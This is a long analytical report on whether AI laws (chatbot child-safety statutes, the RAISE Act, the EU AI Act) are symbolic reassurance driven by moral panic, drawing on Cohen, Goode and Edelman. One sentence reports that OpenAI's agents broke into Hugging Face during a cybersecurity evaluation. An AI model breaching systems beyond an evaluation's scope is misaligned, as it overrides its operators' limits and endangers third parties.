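# AI regulation as symbolic reassurance: moral panic, late rules and the law that already applies to AI firms

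## The claim and the law it concerns

Since 2021, legislators in New York City, several US states and the European Union have passed laws specifically for artificial intelligence (AI). These laws cover software that sorts job applicants, companion chatbots (programs that people talk to much as they would to a friend), and the safety plans of companies that build the most capable AI models. The pace has picked up lately. In 2026, US state legislators introduced around 100 bills on chatbots alone, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026).

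Critics often say that AI laws are what scholars call symbolic legislation, meaning laws that mainly express concern or calm the public and do little to change the conduct they address. Many critics also describe the mood behind these laws as a moral panic, a wave of public alarm, out of proportion to the evidence, about a supposed threat to shared values. Some add that courts and regulators can already deal with AI companies under older, general law. Other people think that the alarm is justified and that the new rules do make companies change their products.

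### The argument in numbered premises

Few people state the critical argument in full. Its parts turn up separately in think-tank reports, law reviews, blogs and the remarks of campaigners. Put together, they look like this:

1. Public alarm about AI exceeds the evidence of harm.
2. Alarm pushes legislators towards quick, visible action.
3. AI changes faster than legislators and agencies can write and apply rules specific to it.
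4. Rules made in this way do not change what AI firms do.

The conclusion is that such rules reassure more than they constrain. A companion claim often comes with it:

5. Existing law already binds AI firms.

The conclusion depends mostly on premise 4. Premises 1 to 3 explain why legislators might write ineffective rules, but someone can reject all three and still think that a particular law is empty, because a legislature can face a real danger, take its time, and still pass an ineffective law. For the law to reassure the public, people must also believe that it has dealt with the problem, which they can't do if they have never heard of it.

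In this report, a rule constrains a firm if it causes the firm to change what it builds, sells or discloses. If a law makes a company withdraw a useful product, premise 4 is false of that law, even if the result is bad.

Premise 5 is logically separate from the rest. Existing law and new rules might both bind AI firms, and a new rule is not symbolic just because an older one covers the same ground. Critics include premise 5 to answer the obvious worry that nobody could hold AI firms accountable without new rules.

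### How law reaches a company

A statute is a law that a legislature passes and, in an American state, the governor normally signs. Statutes often leave the details to a regulator, a government agency that supervises companies and issues rules they must also obey. For example, New York's RAISE Act, a statute on the most capable AI models, gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In the European Union, a "regulation" is itself a kind of statute and applies directly in every member state, while a "directive" sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own law.

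In the United States, enforcing a law against a company often falls to a state's attorney general, its chief law officer, who can take the company to court on the state's behalf. Eight states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in October 2026, alleging that the chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults in breach of state consumer-protection law, as Levy reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). A state that wins may obtain a civil penalty, money the company pays to the state as punishment, without a criminal conviction. Under the chatbot law that New York's governor signed the same month, the penalty can reach $25,000, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Levy adds that a court could also shut the chatbot down or order the developer to destroy data, which may be a greater threat than the penalty.

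In a private lawsuit, an injured person or their family sues and receives any damages. Some statutes expressly allow these suits by creating a private right of action, while others leave enforcement to officials. Most of the recent chatbot laws rely on attorneys general, but California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington also let private people sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, opposed a draft of the New York chatbot bill partly because private suits would create "unquantifiable litigation risk". A few proposals would make certain chatbot behaviour a crime; the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) lists a Tennessee proposal with a Class A felony.

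Laws also differ in when they act. Advance regulation imposes duties that a company must meet before or during sale, whether or not its product has hurt anyone. For example, California's child-safety laws of September 2026 require chatbot operators to assess the risks of their chatbots before releasing them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan defended the package by comparing technology with cribs and car seats, which manufacturers must make safe from the start, as the Associated Press reported in *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

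Under liability after harm, by contrast, a court orders a company to pay, or to change what it does, once someone has been hurt. Much of the older law in premise 5 is of this type. Product-liability law makes sellers liable for injuries that defective products cause, and negligence law does the same for careless conduct. Consumer-protection law, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, falls between the two types because officials can often act on a deceptive claim before anyone proves an injury.

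Whether a law is new or old is a separate question from whether it regulates in advance or imposes liability after harm. For example, one of the new California statutes works entirely through liability, making large social media companies pay up to $1 million per child if their negligence harms children.

### The laws at issue

The dispute concerns a fairly small set of laws. In the table, "passed" means the date a governor signed the law or a legislature gave it final approval.

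| Law | Place | Subject | Passed | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | New York City | Automated tools in hiring | 2021 | January 2023; enforcement from July 2023 |
| AI Act | European Union | AI systems by level of risk; general-purpose models | June 2024; amended July 2026 | In stages, February 2025 to August 2028 |
| Colorado AI Act | Colorado | "High-risk" AI systems | 2024 | Never; repealed May 2026 |
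| SB 26-189 | Colorado | Automated decisions with serious consequences for consumers | May 2026 | January 2027, unless litigation delays it |
| AI companion law | New York State | Companion chatbots | 2025 | November 2025 |
| SB 243 | California | Companion chatbots | October 2025 | January 2026 |
| SB 1119 | California | Chatbots and minors | September 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest |
| S9051B | New York State | Chatbot features for minors | October 2026 | January 2027 |
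| SB 53 | California | Safety disclosures for the most capable models | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York State | Safety disclosures for the most capable models | December 2025; amended March 2026 | January 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | European Union | Defective products, including software | October 2024 | December 2026 |

The wait between the dates in the last two columns varies a lot. Companies have nine weeks to prepare for New York's S9051B, a period LaCasse calls a "short turnaround" in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The EU's AI Act takes four years to come fully into effect, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The July 2026 amendment, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the dates for high-risk systems.

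Colorado's first AI act never applied to anyone, because the governor signed its replacement weeks before it was due to start, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The replacement's start date is also uncertain because of a legal challenge by the AI company xAI, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Most of the general law in premise 5 would not fit in a table like this one. American courts built much of product-liability and negligence law case by case over a century or more, so it has no single date of passage.

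### Who holds which premise

Hardly anyone defends all five premises, and people who agree on one of them often want opposite things done.

Premises 1 and 2 come mostly from innovation think tanks and from writers concerned with civil liberties online. Techdirt (2026), a technology-policy blog, attributes the chatbot laws to the same moral panic that earlier met cyberbullying and social media. It says that after a few tragic stories, lawmakers "desperate to show they're doing something" go after the most visible technology. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, takes a milder position. Its analyst Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns against moral panic and a rush to regulate, but accepts that recent child suicides and violent shootings "establish a clear need for effective chatbot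 regulations". So one can accept premise 1, about the size of the alarm, and still think there is some cause for alarm.

Some of the material for premise 2 comes from legislators. When the New York Assembly unanimously passed the state's chatbot bill, its sponsor, Alex Bores, said lawmakers could no longer look parents in the eye and tell them "we are not taking the safety of their children seriously", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. A critic may read this as a wish for visible action, and a supporter as a representative answering constituents. Bores also cited a substantive reason, the death of Adam Raine, a California teenager whose family blames his suicide on conversations with ChatGPT.

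Premise 3 has the widest support, but its supporters draw different conclusions from it. Josh Lowenthal, who helped to write one of California's new child-safety laws, told the Associated Press that technology "is moving faster than government can put guardrails in", and meant this as a reason to legislate now. The legal scholar Dickinson makes much the same observation in *Law Proofing the Future* but concludes that "the law must not chase it". Dickinson argues that new technologies provoke "wonder, then fear, then legislation", and that legislators then write down answers before anyone knows what the questions are. Dickinson would mostly leave courts to apply old principles to new facts, and so accepts premises 1, 2, 3 and 5.

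Dickinson and Techdirt do not really hold premise 4. Dickinson complains that technology-specific statutes suppress experimentation and protect established companies. Techdirt predicts that California's SB 243 will lead chatbot companies to push crisis-line numbers at any hint of distress, or to cut the conversation off. Both argue that the rules change what firms do for the worse, which conflicts with the charge that the legislation is symbolic.

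Premise 4 is more common among sociologists of law, other researchers who study how companies respond to rules, and safety advocates who want stronger ones. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of empirical research, warns of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts the paperwork and review procedures a regulator expects but doesn't change its underlying practice. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, objects that both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act depend mainly on companies' own assessments, in which the company chooses the method, runs the test and publishes the result. Belli co-founded the machine-learning ethics team at what was then Twitter.

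Campaigners for children's safety make the charge more bluntly. In The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*, James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger" after industry lobbying. CalMatters (2025) reported that by then a technology trade association had come to support the bill and child-safety groups had turned against it. A year later Steyer described New York's S9051B as the strongest law of its kind in the country. He was therefore objecting to a weak statute rather than to legislation itself.

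Some people who find AI law too heavy also criticize it as empty. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act asks too much of high-risk systems, and calls the 2026 amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they allowed more time without fixing this problem.

Premise 5 also has supporters on both sides. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people who work in ethics and policy probably tend to overestimate the threat from a new technology and underestimate how far existing law, such as product liability, can reach. The article also describes a significant risk that regulation "will remain toothless" against economic and political power, which is close to premise 4. The privacy group EPIC helped write a 2025 paper on how existing laws apply to chatbots that children use, and in 2026 it helped draft a model bill for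 new laws, so it evidently doesn't think the reach of existing law is a reason to stop seeking more. The Business Council of New York State reached the opposite view from a narrower version of the premise, arguing that legislators should let the state's months-old companion-chatbot law work before adding another.

The remedies are therefore hard to reconcile. In Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, the law professor Jess Miers and the student Ray Yeh want to reduce the legal risk for companies whose chatbots try to help people in distress. Their model is Section 230, the US law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what users post. Similar protection for chatbots would presumably also weaken the older liability law that premise 5 relies on. Ambrose would keep some narrow new rules, with better parental controls and a setting on a child's device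 that tells apps the user is under age. Ambrose would drop age checks for all users, time limits and outright bans. Belli wants outside checks like those in European food law, which defines "safe" and has national authorities take samples to see whether companies comply.

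## What a moral panic is, and whether concern about AI is one

People who argue Premise 1, that public alarm about AI exceeds the evidence of harm, usually call the alarm a moral panic. Sociologists developed the term in Britain in the late 1960s to describe reactions to drug-taking and to fights between teenagers at the seaside. They use it more exactly than people do in political argument, and they have disagreed for decades about whether anyone can measure its central element.

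### Mods and Rockers

From 1964 onwards, crowds of young people gathered on public holidays in English resorts such as Clacton, Brighton and Margate, and some of them fought or broke things. Newspapers described them as two warring gangs, the Mods and the Rockers. In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, Cohen (1972) found that the crowds had little organisation, and he became more interested in how everyone else reacted.

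Cohen defines a moral panic as a process in which a condition, event or group comes to be seen as a threat to society's values and interests. The mass media stereotype it, and editors, bishops and politicians speak out against it. Experts then offer diagnoses and remedies, and eventually the problem fades from view or gets worse. Cohen calls the people seen as the threat "folk devils", whom society treats as examples of what not to be.

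Cohen also describes "moral entrepreneurs", people who campaign against behaviour they find immoral or threatening. One owned a small hotel in a resort Cohen calls Beachside. In 1966 he called a public meeting to find "a severe and final deterrent", and about 400 people came. Their favourite suggestion was to bring back birching. The hotelier told Cohen that the country needed "an emergency law".

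Councillors in another resort voted by about forty to ten to ask the government for a new sentence of forced work, but no legislation followed. The police drew up elaborate "secret" plans and leaked them before each holiday. Cohen thought they did this partly to reassure the public "that something was being done". If a weekend then passed quietly, people could credit the police plans, so the lack of trouble was not taken as evidence that the warnings were wrong.

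According to *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008), legislators strengthened a drugs law that was already on its way and introduced another on criminal damage as a direct response to the panic. Critcher reports Cohen's view that these measures were "as much ritualistic as effective". The suspicion that moral panics produce laws for show is therefore about as old as the concept itself.

### The five criteria

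In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into a checklist. As Critcher summarises it, a moral panic has five features:

- Concern: people worry more than before about what some group is doing, as polls, news coverage and lobbying may show.
- Hostility: they treat the group as an enemy of respectable society.
- Consensus: society as a whole, or a large part of it, agrees that the threat is real and serious and that the group is causing it.
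- Disproportionality: public concern is greater than the objective harm would justify.
- Volatility: the panic erupts and subsides quickly, though the same issue may return.

Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks this list leaves out two things that were essential for Cohen. One is the moral character of the reaction, including much public soul-searching. The other is that people treat the behaviour as a symptom of some wider decline, such as family breakdown or the collapse of authority.

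### Panics about technology

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied, aged 6 to 16, were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) places her study in a series of panics that runs from novels through comic books and television to smartphones, and divides the pattern into four stages.

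The cycle starts when people connect a new technology with some change that already troubles them, such as youth violence or worsening mental health. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have little theory to carry over from the last technology, so they ask the same basic questions about addiction and aggression again. Their results come too late to guide policy, and by then a newer technology has caught the public's attention.

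Orben's second stage is close to premise 2, because politicians gain from looking tough on an industry and protective of children whether or not their measures work. In 1954 Senator Estes Kefauver won attention by investigating comic books, which a prominent psychiatrist had blamed for delinquency. Restrictive comic-book laws followed, but adolescent aggression remained a problem.

In Orben's account, evidence rarely settled the earlier worries. People mostly stopped asking about a technology once a newer one came along, so this history doesn't quite show that their fears were false. A long run of doubtful alarms is a reason to check the next one carefully, but it can't show that chatbots are harmless.

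The policy analyst Adam Thierer draws a stronger conclusion from similar material. His *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013) examines how people argue from fear about information technology. Its main examples are online child safety, privacy and cybersecurity, according to the abstract posted on the Technology Liberation Front (2013), a blog opposed to internet regulation. Where such worries are valid, Thierer prefers education, experiment and learning to cope over rules that restrict a technology in advance. Dickinson cites a later book by Thierer to support the claim that, more often than not, "the instinct to legislate outruns its justification".

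*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies the idea of moral panic to AI and calls 2023 and 2024 "banner years" for technopanics. It defines a technopanic as "intense public, political, and academic responses" to a new medium or technology. An intense response to a real danger would also fit this definition, because it doesn't require any exaggeration. Thierer's other term, "threat inflation", applies only to exaggerated threats, so anyone who uses it has to show how large the threat really is.

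### Out of proportion to what?

That is the main objection to the concept of moral panic. In the 1970s, Stuart Hall and colleagues described British alarm about mugging as a moral panic, arguing that the crime figures were not dramatically worse than before. In *Mugging as a Moral Panic* (1995, first published in 1986), Waddington replies that they confused rates of change with increments of change. Suppose robberies rise from 100 to 150 in one year and to 210 in the next. The rate of increase has dropped from 50% to 40%, but the yearly increase has grown from 50 robberies to 60. Someone who looks only at the rate could say the problem is easing even though more people are robbed each year.

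Waddington also argues that Hall and colleagues had no criteria for judging whether a reaction was proportionate, and that without such criteria nobody can distinguish a panic from a sober assessment of a serious problem.

Garland accepts part of this. He thinks researchers can count offences and estimate damage with reasonable objectivity. But a panic usually also concerns a potential threat or a moral wrong, and an analyst who calls moral alarm a "panic" may simply not share the values of the people who are alarmed. Garland gives the example of Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics and set out to debunk the one about child pornography on the internet. Jenkins found that the material was common and worse than expected, and ended up trying to raise public concern.

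Goode (2008) defends the concept in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, and points out that some critics contradict themselves by saying both that nobody can compare concern with threat and that the concern was a rational response to the threat. Goode offers clues for spotting disproportion. Reporters may pass on horror stories that turn out to be false, present a rare outcome as typical, or use words like "epidemic" and "scourge". In 1966, for instance, a New Jersey official called LSD a greater threat to the country than the Vietnam War. Goode also compares reactions to similar harms, and notes that alcohol damaged fetuses for years without anything like the outcry over "crack babies", a syndrome that turned out not to exist.

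These clues are useful, but most of them measure the language rather than the danger. People can describe a serious threat in lurid terms.

Cohen answered the critics in the introduction to the 2002 edition. Cohen says that calling something a moral panic means that people have exaggerated it, either in itself or compared with more serious problems, not that it never happened. Sometimes simple arithmetic can show the exaggeration. If about 200 people a year make false asylum claims, it is an exaggeration to say that they are flooding the country. Cohen concedes that emotion and symbolism don't convert into statistics like these, and that insisting on a universal measure is in tension with admitting that the measure is socially constructed. Cohen still maintains that moral panics are volatile, and treats a "permanent moral panic" as a contradiction in terms.

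Cohen grants that the term has mostly been used by liberals and the left to dismiss conservative worries. The opposite error is to react too little to something terrible. Cohen calls this denial, and would welcome "something like moral panics" about mass atrocities.

### Four of the criteria applied to AI

Three worries about AI have shaped legislation: that chatbots harm children, that deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio) will swing elections, and that people will lose control of advanced AI systems.

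Concern about AI is widespread. In September 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, while 10% were more excited than concerned. Before the 2024 presidential election, Pew found that 57% were extremely or very concerned about people using AI to spread false information about the candidates. In a YouGov poll in mid-2025, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. The hundred or so state bills on children and chatbots in 2026 are a fair sign of political concern. But someone who tells a pollster they are "very concerned" may not think about the subject again for months, so these figures establish worry but not panic.

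Hostility is harder to find in its classic form. Cohen writes that a successful panic needs a suitable enemy, "a soft target, easily denounced, with little power", and a suitable victim, someone the public can identify with. Children are ideal victims in this sense. AI companies fit the role of enemy badly because they are rich and can hire lobbyists and lawyers. Election deepfakes have no single villain, since their makers range from anonymous pranksters to official campaigns.

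Some of the people most likely to be cast as folk devils in a panic about loss of control of AI helped to raise the alarm. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics sometimes suspect that such warnings are a form of advertising. Garland describes a loose precedent, in which record producers tried to provoke a panic about drugs at raves because it would be good publicity. Advertising explains less well why academics such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also signed.

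By 2026 there was broad agreement that children's use of chatbots was a serious problem, and New York's Assembly passed its bill unanimously. Pew found that Republicans and Democrats were nearly equally concerned about election fakes. There is no such agreement about losing control of AI, and specialists who have read the same research differ enormously about the danger.

Volatility is hard to test for in anything recent, because nobody can know that a worry is short-lived until it has passed. Concern about chatbots and children has lasted at least since the first widely reported lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, in October 2024, which is already long for a panic. Fear of deepfakes tends to rise before elections and fall afterwards, which fits the theory. The risk of losing control of AI drew intense attention in 2023, had become a lower priority for governments by early 2025, and regained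 attention in 2026.

Garland's missing elements also separate the three worries. Fear of losing control of AI is mainly fear of a physical danger. Garland and other sociologists usually distinguish moral panics from reactions to such dangers, including nuclear accidents and global warming. Cohen likewise didn't count the scare over mad cow disease as a *moral* panic. Concern about children and chatbots is much closer to the original type. It includes strong feelings about sex, friendship and what childhood should be like, and campaigners often present chatbots as a continuation of what social media did.

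### How large are the harms?

Premise 1 depends mainly on the fifth criterion, disproportionality, and there is some evidence that alarm about election deepfakes was disproportionate. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They argued that in most of the deceptive cases, people could have made similar content cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. So the predictions for 2024 look exaggerated. This evidence is not conclusive for later elections, because the tools have improved, campaigns use them more openly, and counting fakes doesn't measure how many votes they changed.

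Loss of control is a different kind of problem because the feared event would happen at most once. The fact that it hasn't happened yet is weak evidence that it won't, and how much alarm is reasonable depends on a probability that nobody can measure directly. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 sees a risk 500 times smaller than someone who puts it at 5%. The same speech in a legislature will sound hysterical to the first person and restrained to the second, and calling the concern a panic does not help settle which estimate is right.

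### A worked example: ChatGPT and suicidal planning

For chatbots there is at least a number. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time:

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week.

Many people find this figure shocking, and it shows that a very large number of people in danger are talking to a chatbot. Whether it is high depends on how common suicidal planning is among similar people anyway. In the US government's 2023 health survey, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. That is more than nine times OpenAI's 0.15%, but OpenAI's figure covers only a week.

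To compare them, one has to know for how much of the year a person who makes a plan is actively planning. If the average is *w* weeks, then the share of adults who are planning in any given week is

1.4% × *w* / 52.

If *w* is one week, this comes to about 0.03%, and OpenAI's figure is over five times as high. If *w* is twelve weeks, it comes to about 0.32%, more than twice OpenAI's figure. The two match at roughly five and a half weeks. The survey doesn't report *w*, so whether the same count looks alarming or reassuring depends on the value assumed for it.

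Even with a good estimate of *w*, the comparison would have problems. ChatGPT's users live around the world, and many are younger than the adults in the American survey. Some people who are planning suicide never mention it to a chatbot, and OpenAI's software will misclassify some conversations. More importantly, the comparison provides no evidence about cause. People in distress may turn to ChatGPT because they are already suicidal, and the conversation might help them, harm them or make no difference.

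Deaths raise the same difficulty. The World Health Organization's figures imply about 9 suicides a year for every 100,000 people. At that rate, there would be about 72,000 suicides a year among 800 million users, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT affected none of them. Journalists could therefore find tragic cases every week even if the product were harmless, so individual stories can't establish that there is an epidemic. But if the chatbot raised the rate by just 1%, it would cause about 720 additional deaths a year. These would be almost invisible in national statistics, so flat suicide figures can't establish that the product is safe.

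Better evidence would compare similar people who do and don't use chatbots, or examine what chatbots tell people at risk. OpenAI has published a little evidence of the second kind. In its own test on conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated version of GPT-5 responded as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. The test used deliberately hard cases, so it would be wrong to multiply the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people. The improvement does show that a company can change how its chatbot responds, which matters for regulation whatever the total harm turns out to be. The families suing over suicides don't need to prove an epidemic either, since their cases concern what a chatbot did in particular conversations.

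### Is the alarm a panic?

Several organisations say that much of the concern about AI is a moral panic. In 2023 Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argued that fear of generative AI was following the same course as earlier technology panics, and urged caution about regulating. Techdirt and, more mildly, ITIF's analyst Ambrose make the same charge about concern over chatbots and children.

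The case for calling concern about AI a moral panic is strongest on the 2024 deepfakes, where people made fairly specific predictions that mostly failed. On children, its proponents are right that a few terrible stories can't establish how common the harm is. But calling the concern disproportionate also requires evidence that the harm is small, and the existing evidence doesn't show that.

The usual reply to the sceptics is that recent events have made their view outdated. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. That makes it hard to call worries about control pure speculation, although a single break-in doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. Jenkins's experience researching child pornography may be the closest parallel, because it shows how someone with good reasons for being sceptical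 in general can still be wrong about the next case.

Social pressure can also discourage people from calling a reaction a moral panic. Garland observes that sociologists avoided using the term for the reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001, even though it seemed to meet the criteria, probably because it would have been cruel to say so amid so much grief. People may hesitate in the same way when bereaved parents testify to a legislature, so a lack of open dissent there is weak evidence that the proposed law is proportionate.

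### Why empty laws don't need a panic

Research on moral panics gives only mixed support for the claim, often made by critics, that a panic will lead to laws that are just for show. Critcher reports that the legal changes that follow panics are often symbolic, and that a panic may end once a new law appears to have resolved the problem. But some panics have produced very strict laws. Garland links the American panic over drugs to the growth of mass imprisonment, and recurring panics about sex offenders to an intrusive system of supervision and confinement. Someone convinced that the alarm about AI is a panic might just as reasonably expect rules that are too strict as rules that are symbolic.

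A justified worry can also lead to an empty law, and the comic-book laws are an example. Youth violence was a real problem in the 1950s, and on Orben's account, blaming comics let politicians avoid harder subjects such as inequality. Politicians have similar incentives when the danger is real, because a legislator gets credit for a child-safety law on the day the governor signs it, usually long before anyone can tell whether it has changed any chatbot.

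## What makes a law symbolic

As Boussaguet and Faucher argue in *Symbolic Policy*, every policy has a symbolic dimension. A law against murder, for example, expresses a society's values as well as sending people to prison. But critics who call a law symbolic mean that it does little more than express values.

Boussaguet and Faucher give an example of the narrower meaning. Three days after the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015, President François Hollande proposed a constitutional amendment to let the state take French citizenship from dual nationals convicted of terrorism. France's Council of State, which advises the government on draft laws, thought this would have "limited practical relevance". The state could already withdraw citizenship under ordinary law, and the threat was unlikely to deter people who were prepared to die.

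### Murray Edelman's argument

The best-known theory of such laws comes from the American political scientist Murray Edelman, who set it out in *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) and expanded it in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). Researchers studying business regulation kept finding that statutes meant to protect consumers did little for them, and Edelman wanted to explain why consumers rarely protested.

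The argument begins with the idea that some people want resources from a law, meaning goods or the freedom to act, while others want to know that somebody has suppressed a threat. For example, an electricity company wants a particular price and can tell exactly whether it got it. A worried customer mostly wants to know that the company can't overcharge people.

Groups that want resources tend to be small, well informed and organised. They read the bill, hire lawyers, and keep attending the regulator's hearings after newspapers stop covering them. The wider public is large and scattered, and hardly anyone has a reason to study details such as a schedule of electricity prices.

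When the legislature acts, the public gets a statute and an agency to watch over the industry, while the organised groups get favourable details, either in the statute or later in the agency's decisions. Edelman thought the provisions with the least effect on who got what often received the most publicity.

The public then goes quiet, so the agency hears mainly from the companies it regulates. Edelman called the public's silence "quiescence" rather than "apathy" because an observer can see whether people are protesting but not their state of mind.

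*The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (Edelman, 1973) illustrates this with household gas and electricity. Customers would protest and demand public ownership if private companies raised their prices every year or two on their own authority, but few object when a state commission approves the same increases. Economists had found that such commissions typically did little to keep prices low, but most people thought it reasonable to assume that prices would be even higher without them.

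Edelman thought symbols matter most when people are anxious and can't easily check the facts. They matter less with something like a traffic light, because the people who ask for one know whether they got it. A law may also reassure people who aren't the ones at risk. Edelman thought civil-rights laws reassured affluent liberals, whose own rights were fairly safe, while Black Americans in the cities judged progress by what happened to them every day. The theory doesn't assume a conspiracy, since officials want reassurance too and often believe in the laws they pass.

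AI meets Edelman's conditions quite well. Many parents are anxious about chatbots, and almost none can tell whether a new law has made a chatbot safer.

The last step of the argument, that an empty law calmed the public, is the hardest to prove. People may also go quiet because the law worked, because they lost interest, or because they think protest is futile. A researcher needs to show that the problem persisted and that public attention fell soon after the law passed.

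Newig (2007), in *Symbolic Environmental Legislation and Societal Self-Deception*, found something similar in Germany. The Summer Smog Act of 1995 allowed driving bans when ozone levels were very high, but exempted so many vehicles that it did little to reduce the smog. Press attention dropped abruptly after the Act. Attention to environmental problems normally fades slowly, so boredom is unlikely to explain the drop. Newig measured attention mainly by counting articles in one left-leaning newspaper, though the other big national papers showed the same pattern.

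Newig adds that citizens may be willing to be deceived. In a 1994 poll, 86% of Germans supported speed limits on smoggy days, but someone can support such limits and still be relieved when the law doesn't restrict their own driving. Newig contrasts the Act with a 1983 ordinance on large power stations and other combustion plants, which followed public alarm about dying forests and did force operators to cut emissions.

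So far, American chatbot laws don't fit the last step well. Child-safety groups complained that California's SB 243 of 2025 was too weak, and legislators passed further laws a year later. But these groups are organised, so we can't infer from their complaints whether the wider public had stopped worrying.

### Other routes to an empty law

Edelman's public wants protection, but the people the sociologist Joseph Gusfield described in *Symbolic Crusade* (1963) wanted a law partly because it would confirm their standing in society. Gusfield studied the American temperance movement, which campaigned against alcohol and won national Prohibition, in force from 1920 to 1933. Many of its supporters were native-born, middle-class Protestants from small towns who felt they were losing status as Catholic immigrants settled in the cities. Prohibition gave their way of life the government's backing, and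 even people who drank illegally knew this.

But Prohibition also changed conduct. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that alcohol consumption first fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to 60–70%. Gusfield's theory is about why people want a law, and a law they want for its symbolism can still have large practical effects.

The Norwegian sociologist Vilhelm Aubert described a law that suited both sides of a dispute because it was hard to enforce. Norway's housemaid law of 1948 limited maids' working hours and entitled them to overtime pay. When Aubert and colleagues interviewed maids and housewives in Oslo about two years later, they found that households often broke the rules and that many people hardly knew them. A maid usually worked alone in a private home, and the law's penalties were very hard to apply.

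Aubert explained this as a political compromise in *Some Social Functions of Legislation* (1966). Reformers got a statute that treated maids as workers with rights, and their opponents got weak enforcement. Some legislators presented the bill as an important reform, while others said it only put existing custom into law. Griffiths, a sociologist of law who criticizes most research on whether legislation works, still ranks Aubert's study among the best of its type.

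A law can also be symbolic because it is too strict. The legal scholar John Dwyer's *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990) is about such laws. The American Clean Air Act of 1970 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit hazardous air pollutants with "an ample margin of safety". The agency generally assumed that no dose of a cancer-causing substance was completely safe, so the only safe limit was zero. That limit could have closed whole industries, and existing plants would have had only 90 days to comply unless they got a waiver.

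As Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992) explain in *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act*, no head of the EPA found this politically acceptable. The agency put off listing pollutants and kept commissioning more elaborate studies, partly because it expected companies to sue. In two decades it set standards for just seven substances. Dwyer called such statutes "more symbolic than functional". Legislators take credit for demanding perfect safety and leave the agency to be blamed for not delivering it.

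Giovinazzo, in *Defending Overstatement* (2006), replies that Congress overstated its demands on purpose because it expected industry and the agency to resist. Another part of the same Act requires the EPA to set national limits for common pollutants on health grounds alone, without considering cost. Ozone has no known safe level either, so a literal reading would also require a limit of zero, which would mean no driving and no power stations. In practice, the EPA tightened its ozone limit to 0.08 parts per million in 1997, and in 2001 the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that the agency must ignore cost when setting such limits. Giovinazzo argues that the strict wording stops the EPA from making excuses for doing nothing, while officials can still consider cost when they decide how to meet the limit.

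The record on hazardous pollutants supports Dwyer, and the record on ozone supports Giovinazzo. An impossible demand seems to help if officials can find a workable version and courts let them use it. The same issue arises with the EU's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems Raposo considers excessive. Regulators might enforce a milder version of those requirements or not enforce them at all.

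Governments sometimes face pressure to address a problem "but have limited capacity to do so". The political scientist Allan McConnell calls this a "policy trap", in a passage that Bandau quotes in *Self-Inflicted Policy Traps and the Politics of Squaring the Circle*. Doing nothing looks callous, and going after the deeper causes is expensive and may fail. The least risky option is often a placebo policy, which lets the government show that it has a policy without treating the causes.

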